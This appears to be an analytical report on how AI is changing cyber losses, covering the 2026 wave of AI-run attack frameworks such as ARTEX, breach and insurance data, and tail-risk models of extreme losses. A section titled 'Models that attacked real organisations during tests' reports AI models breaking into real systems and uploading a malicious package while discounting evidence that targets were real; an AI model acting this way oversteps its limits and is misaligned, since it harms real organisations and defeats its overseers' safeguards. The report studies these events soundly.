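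The software library curl is a useful test because AI tools had already searched its code thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in this area is a low rate of false alarms, since it can check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. That saves human reviewers time, which mattered in the spring. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users still had to direct the models and check their results at that point.

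### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's NCSC warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, programs in which a language model runs hacking tools and decides what to try next. Security professionals developed many of these frameworks to test their clients' defences. Criminals combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones, and some victims lost services or had intruders in their systems, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

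The attacks were unsophisticated. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the frameworks mostly exploited default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, not newly discovered flaws. The American cyber security agency CISA similarly said on 30 November that the frameworks use the same techniques as before but let attackers reach more organisations and try more routes into each, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, but did not say how many.

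The best-known framework is ARTEX, which the FBI described in an alert on 13 November. Some attacks went from target selection to privileged access in less than three hours, and people with little technical skill could run several at once. In one case, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Most of the attackers' installations that investigators examined used inexpensive Chinese models, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. So the attacks did not require abilities close to those AISI measured in December.

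One ARTEX attack came close to being a systemic event. In October, intruders compromised a cloud backup service from ConnectWise, a software supplier, and tried to reach more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The Vanguard USA reports that the intruders gained access to those systems. But the FBI's Dallas office, quoted in The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026), mentioned only "attempted authentication", so the number of customers with losses may be far smaller.

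On 5 December the FBI warned more broadly that attackers had been using AI since at least October against infrastructure, government and law enforcement, with little human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* connects the warning with recent break-ins at an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Department of Agriculture. *The New York Times* reported that American officials suspect hackers linked to China used ARTEX. The US government has not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* says investigators had not established whether the intruders obtained anything particularly sensitive.

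The increase has a plausible economic explanation. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that AI agents can give ordinary companies the same close attention. Insurance Journal reports that the average ransom payment among clients of the insurance broker Willis is $1.5 million. At $168 an attempt, the median cost in AISI's test, one such payment would cover the cost of running the model for almost 9,000 failed attempts.

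The rise seems to have started late in the year. In the twelve months to August 2026, the NCSC helped with 337 incidents and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The nearest figures for two years earlier are 430 and 89. The categories may not match exactly, but these figures are not evidence that AI had increased serious attacks in Britain before the autumn. Even in October, some security firms saw no increase in incidents, or saw more incidents but not more severe ones.

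### Japan's breach reports

Japan has the best figures on the autumn wave because its privacy regulator requires companies to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it. The regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble*. It had received 303 in September and 1,256 in the whole previous financial year. The daily rate in October was about five times September's and fifteen times the previous year's.

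The regulator also recorded how many people each breach affected, so we can check whether breaches became larger as well as more frequent. According to Sada El-Balad's *تصاعد في الهجمات السيبرانية يطال بيانات شخصية لنحو 260 مليون شخص*, five breaches in September affected more than a million people each, compared with 22 in the first 16 days of October. The share of reports involving breaches this large rose from 1.7% to 2.7%, which could easily be chance.

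The shape of the tail hardly changed. Four of the 22 large breaches in October affected more than 10 million people, which implies a tail index (α) of about 0.74. Two of the ten large breaches in August and September did, which implies about 0.70. Both values are near the 0.82 that Eling and colleagues estimated for malicious incidents before the wave. The counts are far too small to rule out a heavier tail, but the simplest explanation is that Japan had many more breaches of the usual kind, including more very large ones.

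The regulator's figures do not identify which attacks used AI, and *Double Trouble* says only that many are thought to have done so. One intrusion at a cloud provider can also lead several of its customers to report a breach, so some of the increase in reports may reflect common causes rather than more attacks.

The airline Peach Aviation disclosed a breach affecting up to 9.4 million customers, Rakuten Securities one involving about 4.4 million records, and the property company Mitsui Fudosan one affecting 3.1 million customers, according to TRT Haber's account of a *Financial Times* report. None of these figures measures the financial cost.

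### Models that attacked real organisations during tests

In 2026, several AI models broke into real systems while their developers or outside testers were measuring their hacking abilities. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It judged their behaviour reckless but found no attempt to hide it.

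AISI reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain during a routine test. AISI described this as sustained action against real people and organisations. OpenAI has acknowledged that another intrusion, which did not involve Astra, targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

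These incidents are not known to have caused large losses. They matter for the loss record because they fit neither of its usual categories, attacks and malfunctions. Nobody intended to attack the victims, yet the software did far more than malfunction. Two of the safeguards against such accidents, isolating the test and having the model recognise that a target is real, failed together in Anthropic's cases. AISI's Zero Energy range also had a configuration error, but AISI ran that test with the internet off.

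### What surveys and claims record

The most widely quoted estimate of what AI-assisted attacks cost comes from a survey of breaches at 602 organisations, sponsored by IBM (2026). One in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", and these cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Most of the "AI-enabled" breaches involved either deepfake impersonation, in which criminals imitate a real person's voice or face, or malware that uses AI.

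The extra $1 million may have little to do with AI. Most of the AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure, and financial companies were among the most frequent targets. Breaches in finance cost $6.3 million on average across all attack methods. IBM also reports that companies using AI in their own security had breach costs almost $2 million lower, but those companies may be better run.

Other surveys produce very different shares. The security firm Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals and found that attackers had used AI against 84% of ransomware victims, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. Respondents may have counted any use of AI, perhaps even a well-written email. Victims often cannot tell how an attacker wrote a message or a program, so both surveys depend partly on guesses.

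The FBI puts Americans' losses from AI-related cybercrime at $893 million in 2025 (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). That is about 4% of all losses reported to the bureau that year.

Willis examined 5,500 insurance claims from 2013 to January 2026 and found that AI was not yet causing claims on its own, though it made existing threats worse. This is partly because of how insurers classify claims. If a criminal uses AI to write a convincing email and then locks a company's files, the insurer records the claim as ransomware.

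The insurer Allianz makes the same point. It considers confirmed AI losses low but "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg", because most appear under other headings, such as cyber or product liability. Its own definition is much broader than IBM's, and divides AI losses into four types:

- direct losses, in which an AI system itself makes a harmful mistake
- related losses, such as lawsuits from investors over exaggerated claims about AI
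- accelerated losses, in which AI increases the scale of fraud or cyber attacks
- dependency losses, in which reliance on AI makes another failure worse

Only the third type resembles IBM's category. The fourth is also relevant to cyber losses, because AI can raise the cost of an outage it didn't cause. In one of Allianz's cases, a large retailer relied on AI to forecast demand and run its warehouses. When the platform failed, staff went back to paper, picked the wrong products and fell behind. Allianz thinks the retailer's dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the original outage did.

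### Why the averages miss the tail

IBM's average would not be informative about very large losses even with a perfect definition. If each of the 602 organisations had one breach, at most about 150 were AI-enabled. At an average of $6 million, 150 breaches would cost $900 million in total. Adding one breach as expensive as Equifax's, which cost $1.7 billion, would raise the average to about $17 million. So we can infer from the average that the sample contained no such breach, but not how likely one is.

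The survey's 150 breaches would probably include no loss above $1 billion. Under the lognormal distribution that roughly fits Cyentia Institute's data, one loss in 640 is that large, which gives a 79% chance that the sample contains none. If AI had doubled the rate to one in 320, the chance would still be 63%. A survey of this size therefore could not detect even a doubling of the risk of billion-dollar losses. It also records each organisation's losses separately, so it would not show whether AI had made attacks that hit thousands of organisations at once more common.

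Another problem is that both datasets end before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and well before the autumn attacks. IBM's data cover breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and Willis's claims end in January 2026.

### Has AI caused a loss on the scale of 2017?

No publicly known AI-assisted attack has cost as much as NotPetya, or even the half a billion dollars that the Cambridge researchers estimated for WannaCry. The Binance theft in October 2026 was large enough, but official warnings about AI tools that autumn did not link the theft to them. Confirmed AI-assisted attacks have cost much less. In 2024, for example, the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after a deepfake video call deceived an employee in Hong Kong.

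AI helped discover two PHP flaws that became public in October 2026, according to *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. The flaws could have led to a larger event, but insurers had received few claims by early November.

The absence of a giant loss is not yet reassuring. FedEx's full NotPetya costs took two years to emerge, and incidents reach the Advisen database so slowly that many of the autumn's attacks might not appear there until 2029. Theft of secrets by foreign governments may never appear as a loss.

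### What defenders have gained

Defenders can use the same models, and they have the advantage that they can search their own code before anyone attacks it. Project Glasswing gave some defenders a head start on criminals. The browser maker Mozilla, a participant, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite human researchers. Another participant, the security company Palo Alto Networks, said that advanced models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. These are the participants' own assessments. A British government pilot used advanced AI to find hundreds of potential problems in official software, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

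AI can also prove that certain flaws are absent. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The model sometimes had to repair bugs before it could complete a proof. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel, so this is a major reduction in labour.

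Each proof covers only the specific property proved. One, for example, shows that certain programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. A proof does not protect a company that leaves a default password in place. But thousands of products often share a library, so proofs and repairs of this kind can remove a common cause of failure from all of them.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's makers write a fix and users install it. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws in internet-facing systems within hours, not days. Organisations were far slower in the past, as WannaCry showed. The available evidence on how quickly they act now is indirect. More than half of the organisations in IBM's survey used AI agents to detect and contain attacks, but only 18% used them to manage vulnerabilities.

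Publishing a fix can temporarily increase the danger. Google reports that attackers now use AI to compare software before and after a patch, identify the flaw and attack anyone who has not yet updated. Attacks on PHP grew so quickly after the announcement that an organisation could have followed the NCSC's advice, patched the same day and still been too late.

Defenders also can't automate as freely as attackers, because a mistake may stop their own business. Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as advising a human, and warns organisations not to wait for automated defence to protect them. For example, Roth says an alert may arrive in seconds, but deciding to shut down a working system can still take an hour.

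Encryption may be the most important case so far of developers finding a weakness before any known attack used it. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in the methods that protect internet traffic, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI助黑客加速入侵美国机构 FBI促加强防范*. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and withheld the details. They also now plan to complete their own move to newer encryption standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than originally planned.

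## What could AI do to the largest losses?

AI could greatly increase cyber losses by making attacks more common, without changing the shape of the tail. It could also make the largest losses more likely while ordinary incidents stay as common as before. There are reasonable arguments for both, and for expecting defenders to have the advantage once they have repaired old software. Estimates of AI misuse mostly cover ordinary attacks and depend heavily on expert guesses, so we can learn very little from them about the largest losses.

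### More losses or a heavier tail

Under a power law, if n losses a year exceed a threshold t, about n(t/x)^α of them exceed a larger amount x. Suppose that 1,000 losses a year exceed $1 million and that the tail index, α, is 1.2. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Above $1 million | Above $1 billion | Above $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 a year | one every 4 years | one every 435 years |
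| Ten times as many losses | 10,000 a year | 2.5 a year | one every 44 years |
| Every loss costs twice as much | 2,300 a year | one every 1.7 years | one every 190 years |
| α falls to 1.0 | 1,000 a year | 1 a year | one every 50 years |

If losses become ten times as frequent, the rate rises tenfold at every size. If α instead falls to 1.0, which makes the tail heavier, the rate stays the same at $1 million but becomes 4 times as high at $1 billion and about 9 times as high at $50 billion. At $100 billion both changes raise the rate tenfold, and above that the heavier tail raises it more.

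The two changes make a $50 billion loss about equally likely, but they affect the average yearly total very differently. If each loss is counted only up to $1 trillion, ten times as many losses raise the average from $5.7 billion to $57 billion, while the heavier tail raises it only to about $15 billion. Someone watching yearly totals would therefore notice the increase in the number of losses much sooner than the heavier tail.

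The formula leaves out three things that AI could also change: whether victims' losses are linked, how large a loss can get, and how quickly people detect attacks and recover.

### Cheaper attacks

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the supply of skilled people has been the main limit on the number of attacks, and that AI is removing that limit. Prices support this. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. In July 2026 these cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheap ones. Early that year, an unsophisticated attacker used AI to break into more than 600 firewalls in at least 55 countries through weak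 login details, according to *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum), a report from the modelling firm CyberCube.

More attempts do not necessarily mean more losses. Defenders can automate too, and a company with strong passwords can withstand ten times as many attempts to guess them. Criminals also need time to negotiate ransoms and launder the money, and AI may not speed up that work as much.

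A sudden increase in attacks can look like a catastrophe to an insurer, even if each attack is separate. Matthew Berninger of Marsh McLennan, quoted in Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, says that if an attacker goes from 10 attacks a week to 100, it "could start to look like an aggregation". If an insurer expects ten independent losses a year and holds enough money for 21, a new tool that makes losses ten times as common will overwhelm it. The tool is then a common cause of the losses, even if no attack hits two customers.

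Insurers can respond by raising prices, but usually only when a policy comes up for renewal, so claims can exceed their plans in the meantime. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) estimates a 25% chance that claims as a share of premiums will be 10 percentage points above plan, a 10% chance of 20 points, and a low single-digit chance of 30 points. Insurers worldwide should collect about $16.4 billion in cyber premiums in 2026, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026), so 30 points would be about $5 billion. CyberCube's historical comparison is 2019, when ransomware spread quickly and the ratio rose by an average of 30 points in the United States. One such case is not enough to estimate whether to expect another in 20 years or in 50.

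### Faster attacks and faster defence

AI could also raise or lower the typical loss from a successful attack. In the Equifax breach, only 265 of the intruders' 9,000 queries returned personal data. Rich McCauley of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter suggests in Actuarial Review's article that AI could help attackers find the valuable records much sooner. But the typical loss will fall if cheap attacks mainly reach small firms or if AI helps defenders catch intruders earlier.

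Speed matters more for the largest losses because it affects how far malware spreads. If each infected machine reaches 20 others and only 4% of machines have the flaw, each infects 0.8 others on average and the outbreak dies out. If AI makes the malware three times as fast and defenders only twice as fast, each machine reaches 30 others and infects 1.2, so the outbreak grows. If defenders instead become four times as fast, each machine infects only 0.6. A fairly small difference in speed can therefore determine whether an outbreak has a few victims or thousands.

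Cordonnier and Davis (2026), in *Cyber risk in the age of AI*, expect some attacks to spread faster and cause losses sooner, but they expect lawsuits and complex investigations to still take years. Recovery may be slow too. According to the trade publication Artemis, CyberCube thinks a firm's ability to recover may come to affect the cost of an interruption more than the defences that keep attackers out. AI could help staff rebuild their systems, but a firm that relies on AI for this will struggle to recover if the AI is what failed.

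### Attackers who want to do damage

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) suggests that cheaper attacks could attract more attackers who want to cause harm rather than make money, which would make the tail heavier.

For example, suppose that 1% of losses above $1 million come from destructive attacks with a tail index of 0.8, and the rest come from ordinary crime with a tail index of 1.2. If the destructive share rises to 5% while the number of losses above $1 million stays the same, losses above $1 billion become 1.5 times as common and losses above $50 billion become 2.7 times as common. These numbers are only illustrative, and the paper acknowledges that it has yet to calibrate its attackers' costs against real tests.

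Groups linked to governments caused a disproportionate share of the extreme losses that Cyentia studied, which gives the argument some support. However, those groups already had skill and money before AI. Tools that require less of either would make such losses more likely only if many people who lack skill and money want to cause mass damage, and there is little evidence on how many do.

Attackers can also do more damage than they intend. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an AI helping an intruder at an Australian energy utility knocked a firewall offline, though the intruder only wanted access. More automated attacks will probably mean more accidents like this.

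AI could also make the tail lighter. Maillart and Sornette argue that cyber losses are heavy-tailed mainly because organisations vary so much in size. If they are right, attacks on many more small firms would mostly add losses with a low upper limit. Better barriers inside large companies' networks would also prevent some of the worst losses.

If α falls below 1, the mean loss is infinite, and Pal and colleagues cite proofs that pooling independent losses is then no longer a sustainable strategy for insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that when the tail is heavy enough, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium. It cites signs that the tail of AI risk is getting heavier, but its most vivid example, Mythos Preview's discovery of old software flaws, is evidence of what attackers could do rather than of how losses are distributed.

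### Shared code and shared AI

A flaw in widely used software can link the losses of thousands of firms. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, researchers published about 10 critical flaws a day from 2022 to 2025 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Part of the rise may come from growth in the software industry, and each report lets somebody fix the flaw as well as exploit it. But a firm that finds a flaw in shared code pays the whole cost of the search and gets only part of the benefit, so Aldasoro and colleagues think firms may search too little.

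Laux and colleagues expect AI coding tools to make common code libraries even more widespread, which would increase the damage from a single flaw. But if AI makes custom software cheap enough, firms may stop relying on the same libraries, which would reduce that damage.

AI providers are a newer common point of failure. Guy Carpenter's *Outlook on AI Driven Systemic Risks* (2024) warned that somebody who compromised a provider's model could harm every customer that used it. But in 2025, CyberCube and its competitor Cyence both told Guy Carpenter that AI was not yet a serious single point of failure, because too few firms relied on it and an outage would not cost them enough revenue. By September 2026, CyberCube's report was describing a handful of AI models as the foundation for thousands of organisations.

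Such a failure does not require an attacker. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a faulty update to one model would affect all its users at the same time. It cites the view of Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price many linked losses from one AI provider.

Governments can also switch off a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, withdrew it three days later under pressure from the US government, and restored it on 1 July. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that an abrupt withdrawal, apparently this one, interrupted businesses mid-task. Other models remained available, which must have limited the damage.

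The cost of an AI outage depends on how much revenue firms lose without AI. If a company loses $2.4 million in profit when ransomware cuts its revenue by 60%, an AI outage of the same length that cuts its revenue by 3% would cost it $120,000. The outage would have to affect twenty times as many such firms to cause the same total loss. The share of revenue lost will rise as firms give more work to AI, unless they can switch quickly to another provider.

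*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) gives a simple formula for what such events add to average yearly losses:

added loss = q × N × L

Suppose an event at one provider has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost 100,000 customers an average of $120,000 each. The average loss is $120 million a year, but the loss in the year it happens is $12 billion. An insurer can't spread this risk by taking on more customers of the same provider.

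### The highest possible loss

The largest possible losses could grow as companies depend more on AI and employ fewer people who can work without it. AI could also help attackers learn enough about particular equipment to cause physical damage. Mythos Preview has taken over a simulated industrial control system.

The main counterargument is that most cyber damage is reversible. Actuarial Review cites Johansmeyer's view that this keeps the maximum loss lower than for other systemic risks. AI could lower it further by speeding up software repairs, but it would do much less to speed up the delivery of a large power transformer. The maximum loss therefore probably depends more on whether attackers can damage physical equipment than on how many computers they can reach.

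### When both sides invest more

Attackers and defenders can use the same AI tools to look for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who benefits when both sides search harder. In their model, software has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, known as zero-days. The expected number is

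zero-days = A × (N − D)/N

as long as neither side has found everything. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the result is:

| Flaws that each side finds | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

Extra effort to find flaws helps the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same ones, but later helps the defender, because few flaws remain for the attacker alone to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe also note that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour defenders even at low levels of effort.

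This argument applies better to the number of attacks than to the largest losses. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the defender misses only one, but there is a 99% chance that the attacker has found it and so has a zero-day. If that flaw is in software that thousands of firms use, it may be enough for a very large attack. Defenders' gains could therefore reduce ordinary losses long before they reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

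The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, but WannaCry and the Equifax intruders both used flaws that were already public. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the result holds only if companies invest in defence.

Aldasoro and colleagues think costs may favour attackers, because a defender has to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. But a defender can still stop an attacker who has got in.

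*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict* (2025) notes that "offence-defence balance" can refer to how hard an attack is or how much damage it does, among other things. These two could move in opposite directions. If AI stopped most ordinary attacks but left a few serious flaws in shared software, losses would become rarer while the worst ones stayed as large.

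### The transition and the long run

Old software is most dangerous when attackers first get tools that can search it with little effort. Suppose a set of programs has 900 unknown flaws, programmers add 100 a year, and defenders find and fix a tenth of the total each year. The number stays at 900. If AI lets defenders fix half each year instead, the number falls to 500 after one year and 150 after four, and settles at 100. But at the start, nearly all the old flaws are still there, and attackers can search for them with the same tools.

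The long-run level also depends on new software. If AI helps people write so much code that they add 200 flaws a year, the number settles at 200 instead of 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly expect automated searching to favour defenders decisively if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones, though they consider its short-run effect ambiguous.

Firefox seems to be going through this transition. Aldasoro and colleagues report that its developers fixed about six times as many security bugs per month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but say it is unclear whether the pace will fall as the bugs run out. The software library curl, where Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw, may be further along. Both projects have active maintainers, but a machine whose manufacturer no longer provides updates could stay vulnerable for as long as anybody uses it.

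Defenders can also get a head start if developers give them the best models first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that this advantage may disappear when performance approaches a ceiling, because the best model is then hardly better than the one attackers have. The best models are currently 4 to 7 months ahead of open models, which is long enough to update a web browser but probably not every hospital scanner.

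### Attempts to put numbers on AI misuse

The most detailed model of how AI affects cyber crime comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading governments, and calculated the expected yearly harm in each as

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

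Murray and colleagues started with estimates for a world without useful AI, based on incident data and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts.

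In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of October 2025 increased the expected harm, and a model that could solve every benchmark task increased it further. No single factor explained most of the increase across all scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought that more attempts would raise the risk of being caught. This is some evidence against the idea that AI increases harm mainly by increasing the number of attempts, but it is only as reliable as the simulated experts' judgement.

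The results depend heavily on who makes the estimates. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar probabilities of success, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These factors are multiplied together, so if two of them are 70% lower, the total is about one-eleventh as large. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

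Some results may come from the method itself. Expected harm fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues suggest this was partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. They also leave out any response by defenders, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The model is even less informative about the largest losses. It represents each uncertain quantity with a distribution that has a fixed upper limit, so it cannot produce a power law tail however capable the AI becomes. The human experts' estimates became more heavy-tailed for more capable AI, but this reflects their uncertainty about the average yearly harm, not how much individual losses vary. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and recommend modelling it separately.

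*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula and holds the harm per successful attack fixed in its main cyber model. In that model, AI can make attacks more common or more likely to succeed, but it cannot make the tail heavier. The paper also gives a more general version in which the harm can change, but someone would still have to estimate by how much.

Insurers' work on AI is even less quantitative. Laux and colleagues sort AI losses into six categories, without giving a probability or cost for any of them: legal disputes over a model's design, bad information, bad decisions, physical harm, attacks that use AI, and failures of AI suppliers. CyberCube's catastrophe model has a "High" setting that simulates more frequent events, for periods when attacks are easier or attackers have fewer inhibitions, but the user has to judge whether such a period has begun.

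### Signs that the tail itself is changing

More frequent attacks also produce new records and higher totals, so a better measure of the tail is the share of losses above $10 million that exceed $100 million. This share is 6% when α is 1.2 and 10% when α is 1.0. It stays the same if losses only become more common, or if they all double in cost.

Such a change would take a long time to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in α from 1.2 to 1.0, a researcher using the Hill estimator would need about 480 large losses from before the change and 480 from after it. Even if large losses occurred at ten times the rate in Eling and colleagues' Advisen data, collecting 480 would take about eleven years.

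The number of victims per event could give an earlier warning. Repeating Henderson and colleagues' study of insurance claims could show whether events with several victims are becoming more common or larger. A rise in the share of attacks that destroy data without a serious ransom demand would suggest that more attackers want to do damage. For shared software, the most useful comparison is between how long attackers take to exploit a new flaw and how long most users take to install the fix.

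AI providers have short outages too, and researchers could use them to measure how much revenue customers lose per hour and how many switch to another model. If the loss per hour rises from year to year, a long outage is becoming more dangerous, even if none has happened yet.

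## How good a precedent is cyber for AI?

The cyber record is a fairly good guide to AI harms that are financial and repairable, but a poor guide to harms that would kill many people at once or be irreversible. Financial losses from AI are probably heavy-tailed, but incident databases record too few costs to confirm this. Society has coped with cyber losses partly because most of the damage was reversible and skilled attackers were scarce, and neither condition will necessarily hold for AI.

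### The argument in five steps

People who cite cyber as a precedent for AI seldom set out the whole argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI resembles the software behind past cyber losses. It is cheap to copy, many people hold it, adversaries use it, and much of it runs on shared infrastructure.
2. Cyber losses are heavy-tailed.
3. Society has nevertheless coped with them by trial and error.
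4. AI harms will therefore be heavy-tailed too.
5. Society will therefore cope with AI harms as well.

The evidence that cyber losses are heavy-tailed is good enough for this argument, because a few events account for most of the total whether or not the mean is infinite. Society has also coped so far, although some firms have not. It is more doubtful that AI resembles other software, that its harms will be heavy-tailed too, and that society will cope with them. Many pessimists expect the heavy tail but deny that society will cope, because they think that coping with cyber losses depended on conditions that AI will remove.

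Abraham and Sharkey (2026) use the precedent more narrowly. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they predict that insurance for AI losses will grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to a thriving business. That is plausible for ordinary losses, but a thriving market can still leave most of the harm uninsured, as the cyber market has.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses cyber incidents to check its list of ways AI agents could lose money, such as fraud or unauthorised changes to data. All but one of 10,037 public incidents fitted at least one category. This is weak evidence that AI incidents will resemble cyber incidents, because one of the categories, human or process error, is very broad. The paper also does not assume that AI incidents will be as frequent as cyber incidents.

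### How closely does AI resemble other software?

AI spreads much like other software. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology because both could have catastrophic and irreversible consequences. But it adds that nuclear technology needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while a model spreads easily once its developer releases the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In this respect AI is closer to EternalBlue, which anybody could reuse once the ShadowBrokers had published it. Companies also share suppliers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three providers account for over 80% of deployments of the large models that AI agents run on.

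AI risk differs from cyber risk mainly in how AI fails. The insurance economist Martin Eling, who helped estimate the cyber tail, argues that insurers cannot treat AI risk as another form of cyber risk. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises his study. Cyber incidents often involve an outside attacker, but an AI system can cause a loss nobody intended by making a wrong prediction or a biased decision.

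CyberCube agrees. Hinton explains that cyber policies distinguish malicious acts from accidents, and that this distinction stops working when an AI agent breaks into a system because its safeguards were inadequate. CyberCube sells risk models, so it has a reason to stress that AI needs a new model.

AI failures may also be more alike. Text that tricks one copy of a model will probably trick the other copies too, whereas a phishing email that deceives one employee will fail with many of their colleagues. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly notes that nobody updates all employees' minds at the same moment.

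Courts could also link losses. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (Romanosky and Robinson, 2026) identifies five ways AI losses could accumulate. According to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026), one is a "legal shock", in which a ruling makes a common practice unlawful and exposes many companies at once.

### Why AI losses are probably heavy-tailed

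Earthquakes, wildfires and nuclear accidents also have heavy-tailed costs, so cyber is not the only reason to expect a heavy tail in AI losses. The cyber record is more useful for showing what causes the tail. Maillart and Sornette attribute it mainly to differences in the size of organisations, and shared software adds events with many victims. Both causes apply to financial losses from AI, because the same firms will suffer those losses and will depend on a few providers.

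Deaths are different, because a person's vulnerability doesn't depend on the size of their employer. The number of deaths in one event depends mostly on how many people a single failure can reach. A driverless taxi that hits a pedestrian usually harms one person, while a faulty update to a whole fleet could harm hundreds. So we should expect a heavy tail of deaths from AI only where failures can spread or share a cause.

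### What the incident records contain

Researchers have collected well over a thousand AI incidents, but the data are mostly counts. According to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), the MIT AI Risk Initiative's yearly count rose from 179 in 2023 to 307 a year later, and reached 453 in 2025. Eling examined four databases of incidents and lawsuits and found growth of about 30% to 62% a year. He warns that the increase partly reflects wider use of AI and changes in reporting, and that these figures are not estimates of insured losses.

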